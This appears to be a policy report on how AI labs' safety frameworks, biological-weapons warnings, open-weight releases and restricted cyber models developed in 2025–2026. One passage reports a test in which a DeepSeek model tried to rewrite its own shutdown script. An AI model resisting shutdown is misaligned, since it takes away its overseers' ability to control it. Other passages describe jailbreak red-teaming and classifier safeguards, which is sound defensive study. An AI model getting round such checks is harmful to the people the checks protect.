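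The third condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but it still lets the company weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose three labs' safeguards rate 9, 7 and 2 on some scale, and the lab rated 2 releases a dangerous model. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the other two could both drop to just above 2. The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a lab can usually argue that a second one adds little risk. GovAI makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's old clause, which gave the company a reason to describe the extra risk as small even when it wasn't.

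*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, praises the new version's clearer structure but complains that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without that, the post argues, the framework "isn't much of a commitment", whatever a rival does.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backed away from its own. They thought that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", and warned that this encourages a race to the bottom.

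### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, with the third version of its policy. This version left out the original's requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

By then Anthropic had already made several of its promises less specific. It admitted that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around a required safety margin. Outsiders can catch failures like these only if the rules are precise. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had crowded out better testing,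 and removed the fixed margin. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring that level to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Other revisions added to the policy, including new thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

The third version divides the old commitments into two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, including keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now on the second list. In exchange, Anthropic publishes a set of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks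 of its models.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

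In the policy, Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to match or exceed a competitor's new safeguard, but only if the safeguard is much better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. This makes the race to the top a written rule, and few labs have promised anything like it. However, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up.

Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing while others went ahead would not make the world safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Some of its old requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. GovAI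 notes that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs.

Critics object more to what Anthropic had let people believe than to the reasoning. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had tied itself to the mast. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had used that image more than a dozen times and had urged the commenter to hold the company to it. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider labs' safety commitments worthless.

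The defence works best for a long pause by one lab with reckless competitors. It does less to justify making so few firm promises of other kinds. GovAI suggests some that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain ability. GovAI also thinks that a real pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a report of unacceptable risk will get much less attention if the model stays on sale. Anthropic also gave up the promise before it had fallen behind by keeping it. As late as July 2026, the company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

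Anthropic's promise was also weaker than many people thought, because it had included an exception for reckless rivals from the start, in 2023. Companies that modelled their frameworks on it were copying a conditional commitment that looked like a firm one. GovAI worried that the 2026 change would give other labs an excuse, but that can't apply to OpenAI's clause, which came ten months earlier.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed, within days of each other, having the option to slow or pause the development of the most capable models. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call depends on leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start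 or end a pause. Such statements require almost nothing of a lab, so they are weak signals.

### When the law requires a framework

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most capable models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. GovAI explains that voluntary frameworks, including Anthropic's, served as a foundation for the law. These developers may sincerely care about safety, but publishing a framework is no longer evidence that they do, because the law requires it.

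The law makes it harder for a company to publish a framework and then not use it, but it lets each company define its own thresholds, much as chemical companies set their own pollution targets. It may also discourage specific promises, because if a company must comply with whatever it publishes, a regulator can catch it breaking them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written documents for regulators that are separate from their own safety frameworks. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a compliance framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May to show how its practices align with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes measures that go beyond the law.

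OpenAI's document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is broader than its voluntary framework in one respect. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, arguing that it didn't meet the new criteria and that society needed to deal with it in other ways. But the document for regulators sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the European code requires companies to consider. The two categories aren't identical, but regulation appears to have led OpenAI to restore much of what it had dropped.

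A lab's attitude to such laws is some evidence of how seriously it takes its framework, because a law that makes rivals adopt similar promises should help a lab that means to keep its own. Reviewers for the index credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on safety laws and criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53. But a lab can object to having fifty different sets of state rules and still intend to follow its own framework.

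New York and Illinois go further from 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, so a large lab may worry more about bad publicity.

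Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The index's reviewers welcomed the audits but warned against treating them as a formality. The chemical industry's disappointing experience with auditors lends that warning some support. An auditor who only confirms that a lab followed its own framework could approve a lab whose thresholds are too high to matter.

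## Warnings about biological weapons, 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a new model with added safeguards and a warning that it might help people make biological weapons. Because they still released the models, the main thing the labs gave up was whatever customer use the safeguards blocked. Elon Musk's xAI launched a model during the same period without a safety report and didn't describe its safeguards until six weeks later.

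| Date in 2025 | Lab and model | What the lab said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | OpenAI, deep research | Rated the weapons risk Medium |
| April | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Rated them below High, but added a monitor for dangerous biology requests |
| May | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it "could not rule out" the need for them |
| 18 June | OpenAI, future models | Predicted High capability in biology |
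| 9 July | xAI, Grok 4 | Launched without a system card |
| 17 July | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated it as High, without "definitive evidence" |
| 1 August | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reported an early warning and said it "cannot rule out" that the model had crossed a threshold |
| 20 August | xAI, Grok 4 | Published a model card that called the risk low |

### Anthropic's two-day planning trial

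Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards for any model the company had not shown to be well below its threshold for help with biological weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it still didn't know whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed that threshold.

The most direct test measured *uplift*, or how much better people do with a model than without it. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the Claude group 63 percent, a ratio of 2.53.

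Anthropic had considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4 was therefore just within the company's own acceptable range. An average score of 70 percent would have raised the ratio to 2.8, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on the group's score.

Its other results were just as mixed. The model scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic counted as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well below the 27 that would have raised concern. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake.

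The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous biological content. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It also paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks and tightened its security against theft of the model.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would occasionally block harmless questions, though it expected this to affect little of its traffic. It offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. The classifiers also used a moderate amount of extra computing power. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

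### OpenAI's quiz for novices

In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach High, the company's threshold for meaningful help to novices. A month later, OpenAI applied that label to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that the product might make it easier to build a biological weapon, as well as to make spreadsheets and book travel.

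OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes only a small improvement over earlier models. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3. On a set of 350 virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors. Seven outside experts thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but they also found errors that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

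OpenAI also tested novices. It recruited contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them two one-hour quizzes on making anthrax or the toxin abrin, one with ChatGPT agent and one without.

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

The two trials measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic removed the safeguards to find out what the model could do. OpenAI's novices used a version of the product with safeguards, so their scores show how much help they could get with those safeguards in place. OpenAI also designed its trial to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one.

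OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. One model picked out conversations about biology, and a second, slower one checked whether an answer was safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84 percent of the dangerous content, but about 35 percent of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also trained the agent never to give detailed, practical help with dual-use biology, so a vaccine researcher could lose useful answers. OpenAI promised vetted institutions fuller access, and in 2026 it began sponsoring trusted developers' use of GPT-Rosalind, its biology model.

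Outsiders tested these defences before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI says it patched all of them. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, though it judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

### Google's early warning

Google's framework sets an alert level below each threshold to give the company time to prepare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the company needed more tests to tell whether the model had crossed the threshold itself.

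The warning rested mainly on the judgement of eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios with the model. They then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Google reported "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches, but didn't publish the estimates. Google also used independent testing groups, which it didn't name, and their results were still interim at launch. These groups found the model more capable than earlier ones but inconsistent, with mistakes that only an expert would notice.

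Google added measures to block dangerous answers, reviewed usage for signs of misuse and said it might disable the accounts of people who abused the model. It described these safeguards in general terms and gave no figures for how well they worked. The model sometimes refused harmless requests. Its score for following instructions safely was 9.9 percent lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this score covers every subject, so it doesn't show the effect of the biology safeguards alone.

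### Grok 4's missing system card

At xAI's launch event, Musk called Grok 4 "better than Ph.D. level" (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). The company published no system card, although it had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its models' abilities and risks. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its rival Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

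Other labs had also been late with safety documentation that year. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had published its system card for deep research weeks after releasing the product, and that Google still had no model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post by an outside tester, reported on 15 July that xAI had added basic filters for chemical and biological questions. xAI documented its filters in August in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The card also reports that Grok 4 scored at least 60 percent on the text questions in SecureBio's virology test, where human experts averaged 22.1 percent. Anthropic used its own version of the test and treated any score above the experts' average as a warning sign. xAI concluded that its model posed a low risk, citing its safeguards and existing controls on weapons.

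That conclusion had little published support. xAI reported that, in its own refusal tests, Grok 4 answered at most 1 percent of harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. But it reported no trial with human participants, and it gave no figures for how often its biology filters caught dangerous requests or blocked harmless ones. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the company's approach to preventing misuse disappointing.

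### Whether the labs followed each other

OpenAI was preparing before Anthropic's announcement. In February, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) rated the product's weapons risk Medium, the highest rating at which the company's rules then allowed a release. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that in April OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini with a monitor that blocked 98.7 percent of risky prompts in simulated tests. OpenAI's testers had spent 1,000 hours collecting unsafe conversations. In July OpenAI wrote that its earlier models had been "already on the cusp" of High, but this was after Anthropic's announcement, so the April monitor is better evidence of an independent plan.

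After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Anthropic decided to strengthen the safeguards on its next top model. Both labs were therefore preparing months before either declared that a model might be dangerous.

Google's wording is the closest to Anthropic's. Both said they could not rule out the danger and called their response precautionary. But Google's framework already used "cannot rule out" in its definition of a different danger, a model that could undermine human control. The phrase also follows naturally from how labs test. Anthropic describes most of its tests as "rule-out evaluations", meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and a lab whose model fails them will probably report that it couldn't rule the danger out. OpenAI instead cited a lack of "definitive evidence", and took the same approach to GPT-5 in August.

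The labs also shared tests and advisers. All four used SecureBio's virology questions, which the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, circulates among the major developers. SecureBio and Signature Science, a company with national security expertise, worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Labs that ask the same specialists about similar models are likely to hear similar worries at about the same time.

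Similar capability doesn't fully explain the dates, however. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had already beaten the average human score on OpenAI's set of virology questions, and ChatGPT agent did no better on it than earlier models. The readiness of the safeguards probably explains more. OpenAI's rules require strong safeguards before a model rated High is released, and after months of trials on o3, OpenAI could give a model that rating and still release it.

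The April monitor, the shared tests and the rules in OpenAI's framework are enough to explain its step without any copying. This is less certain for Google, which published less about its preparations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already triggered an alert about hacking in Google's tests, so the alert system was in use before Deep Think. Anthropic and OpenAI may have made it easier for Google to admit a danger in public, but nothing in Google's model card shows this.

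xAI didn't copy the warning at all, since it called its risk low. It added a safeguard that its rivals already had, most likely because of public criticism in the days after the launch. This fits the pattern from the environmental programmes, where a company's earlier conduct predicted how much it would do after joining. OpenAI had a monitor running in April and produced detailed evidence in July, while xAI launched without a report and later published a thin one.

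### Acting without proof

One objection is that the labs had little evidence of danger. Claude Opus 4 stayed below Anthropic's threshold, novices in OpenAI's test gained almost nothing, and Google published no estimates. All these tests also assess only written answers. A real attacker needs materials, practical skill and persistence, and Anthropic calls written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks.

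OpenAI replied in its June plan that it isn't acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding which safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic added the practical reason that working out a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. It preferred to find the faults in its safeguards before it had to rely on them.

This is a good argument for safeguards that inconvenience a small number of biologists, but a much weaker one for keeping a useful model off the market for years. It also makes the warnings hard to prove wrong, because a lab can nearly always say that it hasn't ruled out a risk. A lab's safeguards are therefore better evidence of its seriousness than its warnings are. Judged by their safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI showed far more seriousness than Google or xAI.

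Trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work would indicate the real danger better than any quiz. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was investing in such studies, and Anthropic had funded longer-term research on how much practical skill matters.

The High label has become routine. In August 2026 OpenAI applied it in biology to new versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day that it gave free users a new default model, and by then labs were issuing similar warnings about hacking. The public learns little about any one model from a label that a lab gives to one new model after another. Labs now compete partly on how well their safeguards work. xAI advertises that a later model, Grok 4.6, did best in an outside company's test of refusing disguised dangerous requests while still completing ordinary biology tasks.

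## Developers that kept releasing open weights, and Meta's change of position

While some labs withheld models or warned about biological weapons, others kept publishing open weights, which anyone can download and run. These developers could also have copied their rivals' caution, so a fair account of copying has to include them.

Meta published its Llama language models openly until April 2025. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a capable open model in January 2025, observers began to predict that China's government would force its labs to close their models. But Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that "the open releases have kept coming". Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that by October 2026, Chinese companies had released more than 20 open models that beat every Western one except two American models announced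 that week.

| Developer | Open models in 2026 | Limits on safety grounds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | A policy for future models, in December |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Less hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | None known |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 27B | New restrictions against misuse, according to press reports |
| MiniMax | M4, with some abilities restricted | Full abilities only for selected Chinese research institutions |
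| Mistral | Large 4, announced in October | None known |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Extra safety training for Muse Spark Open; best models closed, partly for security |

None of the seven gave up open releases. Most of the limits date from October 2026 or later, more than seven years after GPT-2, so these developers were at least slow to copy.

### The argument that openness is safer

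Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known case for open models in July 2024, when the company released Llama 3.1. Meta predicted that openness would keep power out of the hands of a few and "lead to more safe AI outcomes across society", in a summary reprinted in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024). Zuckerberg also thought that closing models would not keep them from China, because America's adversaries "are great at espionage" and a stolen model fits on a thumb drive (quoted in Hasnain, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*).

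Zuckerberg extended the argument in Meta's August 2026 letter, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if only one person had a superhuman hacking tool, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to find and fix the flaws first. Moonshot similarly argues that open models help more organisations secure their software, including old systems that get little attention.

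This works best where defenders can act as fast as attackers. A hospital may take months to install a software update, and a new germ can't be stopped with one. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg relies mainly on controlling physical materials and developing cures faster. He adds that labs should keep reducing the risk and change their approach if harm begins to appear, but a lab can't recall model weights it has already published.

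Open weights also come without the filters a lab runs on its own servers. In a November 2026 test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### What Chinese companies promised and did

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments through an industry alliance. Their promises included testing their models for dangers and being more open about their safety work. For a long time, the companies showed little sign of following through. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai still had no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026.

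DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026, about two years after the commitments. It covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to open without server filters and place it in one of three tiers for each danger:

- **L1:** the model is less capable than the strongest open model. DeepSeek may publish it after ordinary safety tests.
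- **L2:** it matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. It needs further analysis, strict safeguards and a committee's approval.
- **L3:** it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish it only if the remaining risk is clearly below the company's red lines.

A model's tier depends on what rivals have released, so it can drop even when the model is just as dangerous. If another lab publishes an open model that is better at hacking, a DeepSeek model that was L2 for hacking becomes L1, and the committee no longer has to approve it because of its hacking ability. Meta's 2025 framework has a similar weakness.

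The committee consists of at least seven people from DeepSeek's own teams and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. It records the safety margin for an L3 model internally, so outsiders may never see it. The policy does constrain DeepSeek in one way, by requiring separate approval for open release, so a model that is safe enough for its website may still be too risky to publish.

There is some evidence of borrowing, mostly from within China. DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the policy appeared about a week after Concordia's shutdown test. DeepSeek also had reason to expect regulation. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought rules might change as Chinese models caught up with the best closed ones.

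Moonshot went further by changing a model. On 24 October it announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to release the weights by 4 November. This is a substantial measure because Moonshot is giving up an ability that some customers would want, and anyone with the weights can test whether the ability is missing. A skilled attacker might restore some of it with further training.

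Moonshot may have been reacting to its government as much as to other labs. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) notes that China had proposed export controls on AI tools for making malicious software a week earlier. But removing data from training takes longer than a week, so the proposal can explain Moonshot's announcement better than its decision to remove the data.

In December MiniMax limited its M4 model after finding that the model could break some published encryption schemes and attack the company's systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that MiniMax said it would give the restricted abilities only to a small group of approved research institutions in China. American labs had already begun limiting models with strong hacking skills to selected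 users, so MiniMax could have copied the idea. But its findings are specific, and the attack on its systems gave it an independent reason to limit the model.

### Meta's letter of July 2025

A year after making the case for open models, Zuckerberg sounded more cautious in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025). He still wanted to share the technology's benefits as broadly as possible, but he warned that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to publish less.

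| Date | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Published Llama 3.1 and argued that openness is safer |
| April 2025 | Published Llama 4, its last open language model for 16 months |
| July 2025 | Warned that it must be careful about what it opens |
| April 2026 | Released Muse Spark as a closed model |
| August 2026 | Published the small Muse Glimmer; sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 and promised to open it |
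| September 2026 | Released Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would open it |
| 12 October 2026 | Released its most capable models, the Muse Wonder series, as closed models |
| 15 October 2026 | Published a version of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open |

The 2025 letter is consistent with the 2024 one if the danger had grown or Zuckerberg expected it to. A company might also write such a letter if it wanted to start selling closed models without admitting that it had changed its mind for money.

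### Evidence that Meta was worried about risk

Before the July 2025 letter, Meta had already withheld one model, its voice model Voicebox, in 2023, and its February 2025 framework included conditions for halting a release.

Meta also treated open weights as a separate risk in 2026. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes additional safety training for the open version and says that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. Lambert thinks this training probably lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only one point. A company that cared only about appearances might have skipped the training, though the loss in ability was small.

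By then the danger of AI models hacking was also easier to see. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute points to at least three recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, hacked other companies.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the two reasons for keeping the company's most advanced technology closed, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Neither his explanation nor the two letters included a test result showing that a particular Meta model was too dangerous to publish.

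### Evidence that commercial interests mattered more

Meta's explanations for keeping its 2026 models closed had little to do with danger. Quartz (2026) reported that when Meta released Muse Spark in April, an executive conceded that the model lagged behind rivals in some areas, and that the company hoped to open later versions. If Muse Spark had been too dangerous to open, Meta should have had even more reason to keep its more capable successors closed.

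The August 2026 letter supports the same reading. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which suggests that reorganisation had caused the gap. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta had rebuilt its AI division in 2025 after critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark tests. A company recovering from a disappointing model has reasons unrelated to safety for keeping the next one closed.

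Meta's business had changed too. In 2024 Zuckerberg could argue that openness cost Meta little because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts* describes how, by August 2026, Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.2 and offering a cheaper rate to customers who let it use their data. Giving away the weights of its best model would have undercut those sales.

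The licence for Muse Spark Open protects some of this income. Lambert reports that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in their products. This restriction does not stop criminals from misusing the model.

Openness also served Meta's interests. In 2024 Zuckerberg said a major reason he wanted open AI was that Apple restricted what Meta could build on Apple devices, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*. Bao reports in *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战* that two years later Meta needed to show investors results from planned spending of up to $145 billion. Bao also cites an analyst who saw a gap in the market because most American rivals sold closed models.

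Meta's safety arguments changed direction twice in 25 months, and each time they suited its plans. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs keeping powerful models for themselves. Two months later Meta did not release the weights of Muse Wonder. That decision doesn't quite contradict his warning, which was about labs that let nobody else use a model, because customers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's service. But it departs sharply from the 2024 argument that publishing the weights was itself a safety measure.

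The models that Meta opened don't show whether it was acting out of caution or for profit. Muse Spark Open was weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open models from that summer, so publishing it probably added little danger. It was also no longer Meta's best product, so a profit-seeking company could have opened it too.

Commercial interest explains more of what Meta did, including its return to open releases, than concern about risk does. That concern may have influenced how Meta prepared Muse Spark Open, and perhaps its decision on Muse Wonder, but there is much less evidence that it caused the closed release in April.

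### Whether Meta copied its rivals

There is little sign that Meta copied a safety claim. Its framework and Voicebox show that it had plans for withholding models before the July 2025 letter, and the letter's wording is too general to trace to another lab. By 2026 Zuckerberg was attacking the way rivals talked about danger. Meta did move closer to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by selling access to closed models, but that is copying a business model, and the chance to earn money from a competitive model is enough to explain why all four companies do it.

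There is little substance behind Meta's caution. Meta published no evidence that Muse Spark was dangerous enough to justify closing it, and closing the model helped Meta's sales, although it disappointed developers who had built on Llama. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that outsiders tested that model before release, but they measured its ability, not its risks. The one cautious sentence in the July 2025 letter could count as mild safetywashing if Meta used it to prepare the public for a commercial decision, but nobody outside the company can show that it did.

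In the August 2026 letter, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no such power earlier that year. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board, so its independence will be hard to judge until it rejects a model he wants to release.

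## Claude Mythos Preview and the restricted cyber models of 2026

Months before Moonshot and MiniMax limited their models' hacking abilities, two American labs announced restricted models within a week of each other. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and kept it off general sale. On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which only vetted security specialists could use. OpenAI had opened the programme behind its announcement in February and was restricting something quite different, so this was not the obvious case of copying that it appeared to be.

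### April and early May

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), participants would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic promised participants free use worth up to $100 million and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

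Anthropic had no plans to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to release models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers, and it planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable model.

That same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies, to be released through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February. Individuals who proved their identity to the programme met fewer refusals when asking for help with security work, and a few organisations could use more permissive models.

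A week later OpenAI added more levels of access and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps people who study malicious software. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

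Willison (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", but admitted having missed the February launch. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) said the move could be attributed to "Anthropic envy", but also said that a safer way of releasing risky models was emerging.

On 21 April reporters reported that Sam Altman had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". He made the remark in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, a Core Memory podcast interview with him and his co-founder Greg Brockman. On 30 April Altman confirmed that OpenAI would also restrict its next security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI released it on 7 May to a limited group of specialists who protect critical infrastructure.

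### What OpenAI copied and what it didn't

| | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2026 | February 2026 |
| What the lab restricted | Its most capable model | Versions of a public model that refuse less |
| Who could take part | More than 50 organisations that Anthropic chose | Anyone who passed the checks, with stricter ones for the top level |
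| Free use on offer | Up to $100 million | $10 million |
| What everybody else could use | Weaker Claude models | GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5, with safeguards |

The difference matters most to people outside both programmes. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model for programming in general, so a company that Anthropic hadn't picked had to do all its work with a weaker model. A company outside OpenAI's programme could still buy GPT-5.5, which came out in late April, and lost only the answers its safeguards blocked.

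OpenAI demonstrated its levels of access with a software flaw that was already public. When a user asked for a working attack, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered a harmless check instead. For a verified user, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would help run the attack against a live website. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained this preview mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

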